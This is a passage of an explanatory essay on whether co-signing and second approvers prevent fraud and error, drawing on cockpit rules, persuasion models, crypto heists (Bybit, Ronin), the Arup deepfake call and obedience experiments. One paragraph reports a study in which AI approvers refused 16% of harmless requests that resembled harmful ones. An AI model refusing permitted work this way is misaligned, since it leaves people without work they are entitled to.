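In July 2016, EASA relaxed its advice and let each airline assess the risks and decide whether to keep the two-person cockpit rule. German airlines said the following April that they would drop it. According to The Local's *Airlines to overturn two-person cockpit rule, two years after Germanwings crash* (2017), the German Aviation Association argued that changing places meant opening the cockpit door more often, which might let an attacker in. It counted 1,074 hijackings since 1931, and only four other cases of pilot suicide like the Germanwings crash. The association said that the rule "does not increase security", according to a statement quoted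 in DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017).

Those totals don't settle the question, because an airline needs to know how many more hijackings the extra door openings would cause and how many crashes a second person would prevent. Even if hijackings were far more common than pilot suicides, the rule might add very few.

Australia's regulator, CASA, also left the decision to airlines in 2018, and gave more detailed reasons. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *CASA Tells Airlines to Decide Future of “Two in the Cockpit” Practice*, the airlines' risk assessments found that the second person did little to deter a pilot and might distract them, touch a switch by accident or overreact to something normal. A cabin crew member in the cockpit also couldn't do safety work in the cabin. The airlines accepted that the second person might help if the remaining pilot fell ill,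 but judged that the other risks outweighed this benefit.

*Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024), by Spain's Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission, describes a co-pilot's seizure on a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville on 17 February 2024, with 205 people on board. The seizure began 36 seconds after the captain left for the toilet. The co-pilot knocked several controls and pressed a rudder pedal with a force of 488 newtons. The autopilot stayed on, though a force of 450 to 500 newtons can disengage it if the rudder also moves far enough. When the captain returned, he tried the normal entry procedure five times before using the emergency code, and the co-pilot then managed to open the door. By then the aircraft had flown for about ten minutes without a working pilot in the cockpit.

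Lufthansa had once required a second person but dropped the requirement after deciding it didn't make flights safer. The investigators concluded that a second person could have noticed the seizure, raised the alarm and opened the door quickly. They told EASA that airlines should reassess the risk.

On 18 May 2026, EASA went further and reinstated its recommendation that two authorised people be in the cockpit throughout the flight. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) cites the Lufthansa incident, three earlier incidents, and the experience of countries that mandate the policy, such as the United States, China and Japan. The policy still isn't mandatory in Europe, and regulators may exempt an airline that shows it can achieve the same safety another way.

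EASA also tried to reduce the problems critics had complained about. It told airlines to keep door openings short, train the attendants and seat them away from the pilots' controls. It advised against using senior cabin crew, so that they would remain available to manage a cabin emergency.

EASA said experience did not suggest the policy had created risks greater than that of locking a pilot out, but it gave no figures for either. The Spanish investigators reported that even the relaxed 2016 advice had included a similar statement. Regulators and airlines were therefore weighing very rare events without good estimates of how often the rule would prevent or cause them. The case against the rule rested on plausible drawbacks that nobody had measured, and a single seizure that injured nobody helped to change the advice.

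### When delay helps

Delay is a drawback, but it can also prevent fraud. The fraudster who wrote to the clerk wanted the money sent that day because by the next day the real chief executive might have mentioned that there was no acquisition, or a colleague might have recognised the email as a common scam.

Suppose the company replaces the second approver with a one-day wait on €500,000 payments, and that 30% of the frauds that fooled the clerk are discovered during that day. The wait saves 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.3 × €500,000, or €15 per request. It needs no approver and causes no wrongful refusals. The head of accounts produced a net gain of €7.75, so the wait is better if the delay costs the company less than €7.25 per payment. An invoice due in 30 days can usually wait a day at no cost, but a deposit due tonight cannot.

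If the head of accounts takes a day to answer, the company also gets some of this benefit from her. The break-even test leaves that out and so undervalues her. But a delay works only if somebody learns something in the meantime, and a clerk who has promised to tell nobody may spend the day believing the email. The company can make a discovery more likely by automatically notifying the chief executive, using contact details it already holds, whenever someone schedules a large payment. Whether a bank may impose such a wait on customers who object is a legal and moral question.

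Delay is also less useful against patient manipulators. Someone who has spent months winning a victim's trust can wait another day, and a fraudster who knows about the waiting period can send his email a day earlier. He then has to keep the lie going longer, but he no longer has to ask anyone to break the usual procedure.

### Limits, reversals and later audits

A spending limit reduces the damage from fraud without making anyone better at spotting it. When the clerk decides alone, the expected loss on a €500,000 request is €50. If the company allows only €50,000 a day to go to a new account, and always discovers fraud within a day, the expected loss falls to €5. That saves twice as much as the head of accounts does, though a genuine payment of €500,000 now takes ten days. The limit has to apply to the total sent to each recipient, or the fraudster will split his invoice. A co-signing threshold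 has the same weakness, since a fraudster who knows that payments above €328,000 need a second signature will ask for €320,000. DORA describes a similar limit in software, where automated checks can block any change that would raise computing costs too far, even if a colleague has approved it.

Making payments reversible also reduces the loss. If the company can cancel a transfer for two days and discovers half of all frauds in that time, it saves €25 per €500,000 request, slightly more than the second approver does, and it blocks no sound payments. However, a seller who knows that the buyer can take the money back may wait two days before handing over the goods, so the delay falls on the seller. Dishonest buyers could also collect the goods and then cancel the payment. Software changes are often easier to reverse. DORA's elite teams usually restored service within an hour of a failure, so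 there was less damage for advance approval to prevent. Nobody can ordinarily cancel a confirmed cryptocurrency transfer, which strengthens the case for requiring several keys.

Auditing payments afterwards costs much less than approving each one. If the company checks one payment in ten, at €10 per check, the average cost is €1 per payment and nobody has to wait. Audits can still deter a dishonest clerk. Suppose an audit always exposes a theft in any payment it checks, and a clerk who is caught has to return the money. A clerk who steals €5,000 then has a 90% chance of keeping it, so the further penalty for being caught must be worth more than €45,000 for the clerk to lose money on average. Losing a job and a reputation could easily cost that much.

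The Punjab economists' proposal to replace prior approval with later audits therefore suits officials who have careers to lose and who buy goods whose prices an auditor can compare. It protects the clerk's company much less against the forged email, because the impostor is probably out of reach and the money will be gone by the time an auditor looks at the payment.

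## Do the approvers judge from separate evidence?

If the head of accounts reads the same forged email as the clerk, she knows no more than the clerk, however careful and honest she is. So a company that requires co-signatures also needs to know who controls what each approver sees.

### What a manipulator gains by choosing the evidence

Someone who chooses the evidence can strongly influence a decision, even if the person deciding reasons perfectly and knows the chooser's aim. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but he must report the results honestly.

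If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty 30%. He gets the most convictions with a test that comes out positive for all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, 60 test positive, 30 of them guilty and 30 innocent. Each of the 60 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts them all.

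A fraudster can do much the same with payments. The clerk's company might receive 100 odd-looking requests, each for urgent payment to a new account, of which 30 are genuine and 70 come from one fraudster. The company thinks that paying a fraudulent request does as much harm as paying a genuine one does good, so the clerk approves any request that is at least 50% likely to be genuine. The clerk would refuse all 100 on appearance alone.

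Now suppose that every genuine request comes with a letter from the supplier, which the fraudster can forge. If he forges one for each of his 70 requests, the clerk learns nothing from the letters and still refuses everything. If he forges only 30, then 60 requests come with letters and half of those are genuine, so the clerk approves all 60, including the fraudster's 30.

The clerk could know the fraudster's whole plan and still have no reason to refuse. But the company gains nothing from the letters, because the harm from the 30 frauds cancels the benefit of the 30 genuine payments.

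Let *μ* be the share of requests that are genuine and *t* the probability that a request is genuine that the clerk requires before approving it. Under the fraudster's best plan, every refused request is fraudulent and every approved one is genuine with probability *t*, so the share approved, multiplied by *t*, equals *μ*. He therefore gets *μ*/*t* of the requests approved, and successful frauds make up *μ*(1 − *t*)/*t* of all requests. If *μ* is 30% and *t* is 50%, 60% of requests are approved and 30% are successful frauds. If the clerk requires 90%, approvals fall to 33% and successful frauds to 3%. The stricter standard blocks no genuine requests here, but it would in a company whose honest suppliers sometimes forget the letter.

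The model depends heavily on the prosecutor's duty to report honestly, which a forger doesn't have. Once the clerk trusts the letters, the forger would gain by forging a thirty-first. A single forger might hold back to protect the value of his letters, but several competing forgers probably wouldn't, and together they would make the letters worthless. The model also assumes that the clerk knows how many letters are forgeries. A clerk who believes forgery is rare might approve all 100 requests, so a manipulator can get more frauds past a trusting approver than the 30 he gets past a well-informed one.

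### Adding a second approver

If the head of accounts must also approve each request, but she reads the same letters and applies the same standard, she approves the same 60, so ρ is 1 in the formula for two approvers. Her skill and honesty make no difference, because she has no evidence that distinguishes a genuine letter from a forged one.

A stricter standard would help. If the head of accounts requires a 75% likelihood that a request is genuine, the fraudster can get only 40 requests approved, ten of them fraudulent. Bardhi and Guo (2018) proved a general version of this in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*. When all the approvers want the same outcome and all must agree, the persuader does exactly as well as if he faced only the most demanding of them. The clerk's approval then adds no protection, and the company could leave the decision to the head of accounts.

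Suppose instead that she rings each supplier on a number from an old contract, and that these calls expose 80% of the frauds and clear every genuine request. Her 60 calls then stop 24 of the 30 frauds with forged letters, and the other six get through.

This works less well if the clerk starts to rely on the calls and approves everything. All 70 frauds then reach the head of accounts, and her calls miss 14 of them.

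| Arrangement | Genuine requests paid, out of 100 requests | Frauds paid, out of 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk judges by the letters | 30 | 30 |
| The head of accounts judges by the same letters | 30 | 30 |
| She phones suppliers, and the clerk keeps to the old standard | 30 | 6 |
| She phones suppliers, and the clerk relies on her | 30 | 14 |

Either a careless clerk or a conscientious one who reasons carefully could produce the last row. The clerk's approval matters only when the head of accounts also approves. If the clerk approves everything, 68% of the requests that remain after her calls are genuine, well above the required 50%. The fraudster can therefore forge all 70 letters without losing the clerk's approval.

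A weaker second test can be useless against a fraudster who adapts to it. If the calls expose only half of the frauds, he can forge 60 letters and 30 of those frauds will succeed. Half of the payments that go out are still genuine, so a clerk who takes the calls into account has no reason to object. The company then loses as much to fraud as it did before it hired a second approver. If the clerk judged the letters as though nobody else would check, the fraudster could forge only 30, and 15 would succeed. The company should therefore tell each approver to apply the full standard to their own evidence and ignore the other's check.

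### Reading meaning into other people's consent

Approvers can have separate evidence and still fail to use it. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who must reach a unanimous verdict and who reason about when their own votes matter. In this model, unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

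The same reasoning applies to payments. Suppose half of the requests are bad, and three approvers, each with a veto, privately see clues that are right 80% of the time. An approver whose clue suggests a request is bad may reason that her veto matters only if the other two approve. Their two favourable clues would then outweigh her unfavourable one, so she approves. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody can infer from the others' approvals what clues they saw.

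The approvers reach a balance when each of them sometimes approves despite a bad clue, with some probability *σ*. A colleague then approves sound requests with probability 0.8 + 0.2*σ* and bad ones with probability 0.2 + 0.8*σ*. A bad clue is four times as likely for a bad request as for a sound one, so approval by the other *n* − 1 people exactly offsets it when

((0.8 + 0.2*σ*) / (0.2 + 0.8*σ*))^(*n* − 1) = 4

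With two approvers, *σ* is 0 and each follows her own clue. With three it is 29%, and with twelve it is 81%.

| Approvers, all of whom must agree | Bad requests approved | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 3 | 7.9% | 37% |
| 12 | 13.9% | 37% |

The third approver raises both error rates. If all three followed their own clues, they would approve only 0.8% of bad requests but would also refuse 49% of sound ones. Few clerks calculate like this, but one who thinks "the others have signed, so it's probably fine" is reasoning similarly, if more crudely.

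A manipulator can encourage one approver to rely on another's judgment. *Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) analyses a sponsor who wants a committee's approval and decides which members get a detailed report, which takes effort to read. He can start a "persuasion cascade", in which one member reads the report and approves, and another then approves without reading it because she trusts the first.

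Say a project brings each of two members either a gain of 10 or a loss of 10, and reading the report costs 3. Anna thinks she has a 40% chance of gaining, which is too low to approve blindly but high enough to make the report worth reading. Ben puts his chance at 25%, so on his own he would refuse without reading it. But Ben gains only from projects that also benefit Anna, so if she reads the report and approves, his chance rises to 25/40, or 62.5%, and he signs. The project passes 40% of the time, as it would if Anna decided alone, and Ben loses in 15 of every 40 approvals.

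The cascade depends on how closely the two members' interests match. If Anna's gain revealed nothing about Ben's, her approval would not influence him. Caillaud and Tirole found that a sponsor does better with members whose interests are closer, and two people in one finance department usually have similar interests. An enthusiast who would approve without reading the report is also no help to the sponsor, because a sceptical colleague learns nothing from her signature. In the model, anyone who reads the report learns the truth, but a fraudster writes his own report, so even a member who reads it can be wrong.

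In this model a larger committee can approve more often than a single member chosen at random, whereas Bardhi and Guo found that additional approvers never help the persuader when all must agree. The results differ because Bardhi and Guo's approvers can examine the evidence without effort, so none of them saves effort by copying a colleague.

Bardhi and Guo also found a weakness in rules that need only some of the approvers, such as two out of three. A persuader who can tailor what each approver sees can make approval certain. He could show all three convincing evidence for every bad project, so that no single refusal would stop it. For good projects, he could occasionally show it to only two of them, so that both votes are decisive. An approver who asks when her vote is decisive would conclude that this happens only for good projects, and would approve. The scheme needs approvers who reason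 with implausible care and a persuader with great control over what they see. Approval is no longer certain if each approver's evidence depends only on the part of the project that concerns her.

### When everyone agrees

Agreement is weak evidence if someone may control all the approvers at once. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan uses this idea to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, under which a unanimous vote to convict acquitted the accused. A ruler who controlled the court could make every judge convict. A single dissent suggested that the judges were free, which made the other votes more credible.

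Dewan's formula also applies to payments. If three approvers judge independently, each following a clue that is right 80% of the time, three approvals are 64 times as likely for a sound request as for a bad one. If there is a 10% chance that someone has arranged for all three to approve regardless, the ratio falls to about 5. If that chance exceeds 14%, two approvals and a refusal are better evidence that the request is sound than three approvals.

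Most payments are sound, so a company can't refuse every payment its approvers agree on. But if they have agreed on everything for years, the company should find out whether they are all relying on the same evidence.

### Bybit's three signers

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, using three valid signatures from Bybit's staff. The money was in a multi-signature wallet whose keys stayed offline. The staff managed the wallet through a web page run by another company, Safe.

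The attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter that page. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid notice, and the alteration affected only certain Bybit wallets, so Safe's other customers saw nothing wrong.

Bybit's signers saw a routine transfer on the signing page, going to the correct address of another of the exchange's wallets. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what they actually signed. When a signer pressed the button, the page sent a different instruction to the hardware device that held the signer's key. The page then restored the original details, so the next signer probably saw the routine transfer too. The substituted instruction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one written by the attackers, who then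 emptied the wallet.

Chief executive Ben Zhou signed last. By his account, reported in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the web address was genuine and the details on the page looked right, but he didn't check the data on the hardware device before signing.

The device was the only place a signer could have seen evidence that the attackers did not control, but that evidence was hard to read. In the examples Rivas and colleagues reproduce, the honest and malicious instructions both appear as long strings of code. One important difference was a field that read 1 instead of 0 in the malicious instruction, but Bybit had signed a legitimate instruction with a 1 in that field the month before.

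A calculation shows why more signers would have added so little. Suppose a fraudster has a 1% chance of corrupting the shared page, which would fool everyone. If he doesn't corrupt it, he has an independent 10% chance of fooling each signer. He succeeds 10.9% of the time against one signer, 2% against two, 1.1% against three and still 1% against ten. Adding one separate check that catches 80% of corrupted pages cuts his chance against three signers to 0.3%.

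More signers would have helped if each had some chance of spotting the code on the device. With an independent 5% chance each, three signers have a 14% chance that at least one notices, and ten have a 40% chance. But making the code readable would help more than adding seven signers who can't read it.

Bybit said outside investigators had found no sign that its own systems were breached. If so, it could have lost the money even if its staff's computers had been perfectly secure. Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025) concluded in *The Bybit Incident* that multi-signature wallets are not secure if someone can deceive the signers, and called for companies to validate each transaction through several independent channels.

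Using separate computers doesn't protect signers if one attacker can get into all of them. In October 2024, thieves took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lender. CertiK reports that the thieves compromised several developers' devices and made each one display a legitimate transaction. Additional signers might at least have given them more machines to break into, whereas at Bybit the attackers needed to alter only one page, however many signers there were.

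In October 2026, a theft from Binance, the world's largest exchange, overtook the Bybit theft as the largest of its kind, according to *Where Binance's $6.3 billion breach ranks in crypto's biggest hacks and heists* (Banerjee, Reggiori Wilkes and colleagues, 2026). Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* explains that the attackers didn't need to steal a key. One of the wallets they emptied split the power to sign between several parties, so that nobody held a complete key, but the attackers could give orders to Binance's own signing service, and it signed what they asked.

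The split also hampered the rescue, because no single key could cancel the permission the attackers had obtained and Binance had to devise a procedure during the attack. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

### Nine keys at Ronin

The Ronin bridge let players of the online game Axie Infinity move cryptocurrency between two networks. Nine computers, called validators, held its keys, and a withdrawal needed five signatures. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the validators, and another belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users.

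In November 2021, when traffic was heavy, the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody withdrew the permission. Attackers who broke into Sky Mavis's systems in March 2022 therefore had access to five signatures. They took cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million, and nobody noticed until six days later, when a user couldn't make a withdrawal.

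If nine separate organisations had each held one key, and an attacker had an independent 5% chance of breaking into each organisation, he would have obtained five keys about once in 30,000 attempts. Because one company's systems gave access to five keys, his chance on the same assumption was 5%. The number of keys required matters less than the number of organisations an attacker must break into, which a temporary arrangement made for convenience can reduce without anyone changing the signing rule.

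### The video call at Arup

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fabricated. The fakes looked and sounded right, and the employee's doubts faded. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million.

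The employee looked for confirmation from other people, as many guides recommend, though this was not a formal co-signing rule. The apparent agreement of several colleagues added no evidence to the original message, because one fraudster had produced both the message and the agreement. The employee discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

The same conversation could have prevented the theft had it taken place before the transfers. The employee would have chosen whom to contact and how, instead of relying on a video call whose participants the fraudster had chosen. Good fakes make a caller's face and voice weaker evidence of identity, but they do much less to stop someone from hanging up and ringing the boss's usual number.

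### Two banks that asked questions

In February 2016, hackers who had broken into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders to pay out a total of $951 million from the central bank's account there. The orders arrived through the usual secure network with valid credentials, so a check on whether they came from the central bank's system would have passed all of them.

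Five orders went through. Four sent $81 million to accounts in the Philippines, and the bank never recovered most of the money. The fifth sent $20 million to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka through Deutsche Bank, where somebody queried the payment because "foundation" in the recipient's name was misspelled "fandation", and the money was returned. The New York Fed stopped the other 30 orders, worth about $850 million. It had looked at them more closely because the address of the Philippine bank's branch included the word "Jupiter", which happened to match a name on a sanctions list.

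The outside banks helped because they noticed a misspelled charity name and a match with the sanctions list. The hackers hadn't prepared for either check, and neither depended on the stolen credentials. But luck played a large part. If the hackers had spelled the name correctly, they would have got the $20 million, and if they had used a branch on another street, the transfers might not have attracted attention.

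The hackers had also interfered with the most obvious check, asking the customer. They disabled the printer that normally produced records of the bank's transfers and struck as the weekend began in Bangladesh, so messages from New York sat unread. A query offers little protection if it travels through a system the thief has compromised, or if the bank sending it treats silence as consent.

### Making the evidence separate

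The simplest remedy for a forged message is to call back on a number the company already holds, not one taken from the request itself or from a recently changed supplier record. The approver should also ask open questions. A distracted executive may just say yes to "Did you ask for €500,000 to go to this new account?", but if she asks what payments he has requested today, he has to supply the answer himself. The call can still fail if a criminal has hijacked the phone number.

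A separate device protects against a corrupted screen if it gets the transaction details from another source and displays them in a form people can read. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, which relies on guesses about some of the exchange's practices, recommends that signers run a checking program on another secure computer and compare the code it produces, character by character, with the one on the hardware device. That would have exposed the substitution. But people do such dull comparisons badly when nearly every pair matches, so leaving them to a machine would be safer.

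Rivas and colleagues suggest an automatic service that checks transactions against fixed policies. At Bybit, such a policy might have limited the wallet to ordinary transfers to a few known addresses. An attacker can't flatter or hurry a program like this, but somebody has to foresee what to forbid, and the program must run where an attacker who controls the signing system can't change it. Trail of Bits also proposes a time lock, which would have given Bybit's staff a chance to notice the change before the money left.

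*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) studied AI agents that need permission to act. When AI approvers saw a display generated from the actual action, the share of harmful requests they caught rose from 30% to 98%, but they also refused 16% of harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones.

Approvers who rely on different information can catch a wider range of lies. The company could ask its lawyers whether it is buying a competitor at all, have the head of accounts work from the signed contract, and ask the receiving bank who owns the account. A forger then has to prepare three consistent lies for people who start from different records. However, the approvers are also more likely to refuse a legitimate request, since any of the three records may be out of date.

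The approvers still need to talk, because one may know a fact that explains the other's doubt. But the bribery experiment with the 30-second chat showed how quickly conversation can make decisions match. The company can ask each approver to record a decision and the evidence for it before they talk, and to give a reason for any later change. This preserves two separate judgements and records how discussion changes them.

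### Measuring how often approvers are wrong together

An ordinary payment log is enough to measure how much a second approver helps. Suppose the clerk approves 20 frauds over several years, the head of accounts stops nine of them, and the company loses money on the other 11. The head of accounts catches 45% of the frauds that get past the clerk, and the company can use that figure directly in its break-even test.

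The log doesn't reveal ρ, however, because the head of accounts never sees the frauds that the clerk refuses. To measure that, the company has to send the same planted requests to both of them separately. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of planted frauds that each approves, and *p*₁₂ the share that both approve. Rearranging the formula for two approvers, and allowing for different error rates, gives

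ρ = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two approvers each approve 20 of 200 planted frauds and their errors are independent, we would expect them to approve about two of the same frauds. If they approve 11 of the same frauds, ρ is 0.5. The company would learn very little from a test with only 20 planted frauds, because two approvers with a ρ of 0.5 would approve none of the same frauds about a third of the time. The company also needs to plant sound but odd-looking requests, because the approvers' errors may be independent when they approve frauds but correlated when they refuse sound requests, or the reverse.

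A single figure for ρ can hide differences between types of attack, since two approvers may rarely fall for the same forged email yet always fall for the same corrupted screen. The company therefore needs to test each route a manipulator might use, and should report the results separately. CertiK recommends regular phishing simulations for signers, which would show who opens a dangerous attachment but would not have revealed that all of Bybit's signers depended on Safe's page. Finding that out would have required making the page display one harmless test transaction while the signers' devices received another, and counting how many signers noticed.

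The simulation with 82 nurses from children's hospitals gives a rough estimate of ρ in a different setting, about 0.49, based on its results for single and double checks. The nurses may have overlooked the same things, or relaxed because a colleague was also checking, and the estimate combines both effects. A company could separate them by telling every head of accounts that a clerk has also checked the request, then randomly giving some the clerk's file and others only the original contract. Any difference in how often the two groups approve the same frauds as the clerk would show how much of the correlation comes from shared evidence.

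## Does a second person help someone resist pressure and persuasion?

A colleague who has no more information than the clerk might still help. Someone under pressure may find it easier to refuse when another person refuses too, and may spot a lie by talking it over. Psychologists have tested both ideas since the 1950s, though rarely with a co-signing rule.

### An overdose by telephone

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the experiment most like the forged email. A researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 hospital nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, said he was in a desperate hurry, and promised to sign the authorisation when he arrived. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, and hospital rules prohibited giving drugs on a telephone order. The nurses didn't know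 the pills were harmless. Twenty-one of the 22 set out to give the dose, and a hidden observer stopped them.

A colleague could have helped these nurses in two ways. About half of those who obeyed said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the overdose, so a colleague who read the label aloud would have told them something new. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, and they needed someone to share their doubts about the doctor.

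In 1977, Rank and Jacobson tried a similar order on 18 nurses who were free to consult colleagues, and only two prepared to give the overdose. The fall from 95% in the earlier study to 11% is far too large to be chance, but the colleagues may not be the reason for it. Rank and Jacobson also replaced the invented drug with Valium, which the nurses knew well, and their caller used the name of a real physician whom the nurses knew. A nurse who knows what too much Valium does can refuse without asking anyone. A researcher would have to vary the drug, the caller and the access to colleagues separately to find out how much consultation contributed.

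In a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, which Simply Psychology also describes, having colleagues present did not stop 24 of 48 teams from following an incorrect drug order. An actor playing a senior physician gave the order while the teams were resuscitating a simulated child. Members of the teams that followed it tended to be worse at challenging one another. The result may differ from Rank and Jacobson's partly because everyone in these teams heard the order from the same authority, whereas Rank and Jacobson's caller spoke to one nurse, who could consult someone the caller had not pressured.

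### Milgram's companions

We can learn more about companions from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962, because he changed the companions' behaviour from one version to the next. An experimenter ordered each participant to give electric shocks of up to 450 volts to a man who made mistakes in a memory test. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 versions, using Milgram's archived records to confirm the results. Five of these versions are relevant to co-signing, and any "fellow participants" in them were also actors.

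| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The participant faces the experimenter alone | 25 of 40 |
| Two fellow participants refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two fellow participants urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| A fellow participant gives the shocks and the participant only reads out the test words | 37 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to go on | 4 of 20 |

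In Milgram's obedience experiments, seeing others refuse cut obedience from 62.5% to 10%, while having someone else operate the shock switch raised it to 92.5%. Splitting up a harmful task can make each person readier to do their part. A company's clerk is in a similar position to the participant who only read out the words if a colleague enters a false supplier in the records and the clerk just pays the invoice. So is a head of accounts who treats her signature as a formality and the payment as the clerk's decision. A co-signing rule should therefore make clear to each approver that the whole payment is their decision.

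A less famous version gave participants something close to a veto. Three people, two of them actors, each proposed a shock level, and the lowest proposal counted. The actors went first and always proposed an increase, but the participant could keep the shocks mild by naming a low number. Seven of 40 participants let the shocks reach 450 volts. When another 40 people chose the level alone, only one went that high. The experimenter gave no orders in either version. The difference could be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that people are more careful when they hold a veto than when they decide alone.

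Milgram's actors always refused on cue, but a real second approver might obey. Suppose a companion continues 62.5% of the time, as lone participants did, and a participant whose companion continues does the same 72.5% of the time, as participants did when two actors urged obedience. If either person could stop the experiment, it would run to the end in about 45% of cases. That is lower than the 62.5% for one person alone but far above the 10% when the actors refused, so under these assumptions most of the protection in Milgram's result came from the certainty that someone would refuse.

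The re-analysis supports the effect of dissenting peers after allowing for other differences between the versions. But only one version had dissenting peers, so that estimate depends on the same 40 people. Haslam and colleagues also point out that many participants doubted the set-up was real, and that recordings show the experimenter often went beyond his script. A recent experiment also found high obedience. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 people went to 150 volts, the highest level in the experiment, when they only had to check another person's answers.

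### A single ally

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the classic experiment on what one ally can do. Students had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, a task that people working alone get wrong less than 1% of the time. Each student sat among six to eight actors, who all gave the same wrong answer aloud in 12 of the 18 rounds. The 123 students agreed with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter never did.

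When one other person answered truthfully, students made only a quarter as many errors. Their errors also fell, to 9%, when one actor broke from the majority by choosing a line that was even further off. A Macmillan psychology textbook describes later experiments by Allen and Levine in which conformity fell even though the dissenter wore thick glasses and complained of not seeing the lines well. A head of accounts who objects to a payment for a poor reason may therefore make it easier for the clerk to raise a good objection.

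The second person can also take that help away. In another version of the experiment, an ally answered correctly for six rounds, and 18 of 27 students resisted the majority completely. When he then joined the majority, the students' errors rose to about the level of those who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when he left the room for an appointment instead. If the same happens in an office, a second approver who objects and then gives in may leave the clerk no better protected than one who agreed from the start, and a fraudster who knows this will focus on whichever of the two has doubts.

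In Asch's experiments, students erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. They erred about as often against fifteen as against three. The fabricated colleagues on Arup's video call formed a similar majority, and judging by Asch's figures, the fraudster would have gained little by adding more.

Later work has confirmed the basic effect, though often at a lower level. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) cites a meta-analysis by Bond and Smith that found an average error rate of 25% in 44 close replications. In Franzen and Mader's own experiment in Bern, students went along with the wrong answer 33% of the time, and still did so 25% of the time when they earned money for correct answers. The experiment repeated the version with a unanimous majority and did not test an ally, so it gives more direct evidence that group pressure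 works than that a second person helps someone resist it.

People are also poor judges of how they respond to pressure. Every student who yielded in Asch's experiment underestimated how often he had done so, and students who had an ally denied that he had made them independent. When Hofling's team described the telephone call to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse. Clerks asked whether they could stand up to a forceful chief executive will probably be too optimistic.

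### First officers and captains

Airliners have a second pilot whose duties include catching the first one's mistakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990. Of the 302 errors it identified, 70 were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error, and at least one such failure occurred in 31 of the accidents. In one accident, the captain did not compare the remaining fuel with the time and distance to the airport, and the first officer did not voice his concern early enough. Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, noted in slides on the study that 76% of these failures left a cause of the accident uncorrected.

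A plane crashed in Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994, killing 37 people, after the first officer did not question an incorrect order from the captain. GAO cites this as a failure of crew resource management, which teaches pilots to draw on everyone in the cockpit and to question one another. GAO found that crews failed to apply these principles correctly in at least a third of the major-airline accidents that pilots helped cause from 1983 to 1995.

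Accident counts can't show how often challenging works, because when a first officer speaks up and the captain corrects the mistake, the aircraft lands and no investigator hears about it. After its study, the NTSB recommended more training in monitoring and challenging. In 2007 Sumwalt still listed monitoring and cross-checking as an area that needed improvement, which is evidence that the problem had persisted, though the training might have made it much smaller. Accident counts can't show what the training achieved either, because they don't compare trained crews with untrained ones. A better test would put trained and untrained first officers in a simulator with a captain who makes a planned error, and count how many in each group object.

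Co-signing has one advantage over the arrangement in the cockpit, because a payment stops if the head of accounts does nothing, whereas a captain's error goes through if the first officer says nothing. A fraudster therefore has to get the head of accounts to act. But signing is easy, and a second approver who dreads annoying her boss can sign to avoid a confrontation.

### Spotting lies together

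Being able to resist pressure does little to protect a clerk who believes a fraudulent email. Klein and Epley (2015) tested whether groups are better than individuals at recognising lies. In two experiments, people watched ten videos of speakers making statements and judged whether each statement was true, either alone or after discussion in a group of three. Business Standard reports that groups were right 61.7% and 60.3% of the time, compared with about 53.6% for individuals in both experiments.

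A third experiment used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which contestants have to judge whether others are lying. Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying* reports prizes of up to £100,000. Groups again did better than individuals, but only by 53.2% to 48.7%, so they were only slightly better than chance when the stakes were high.

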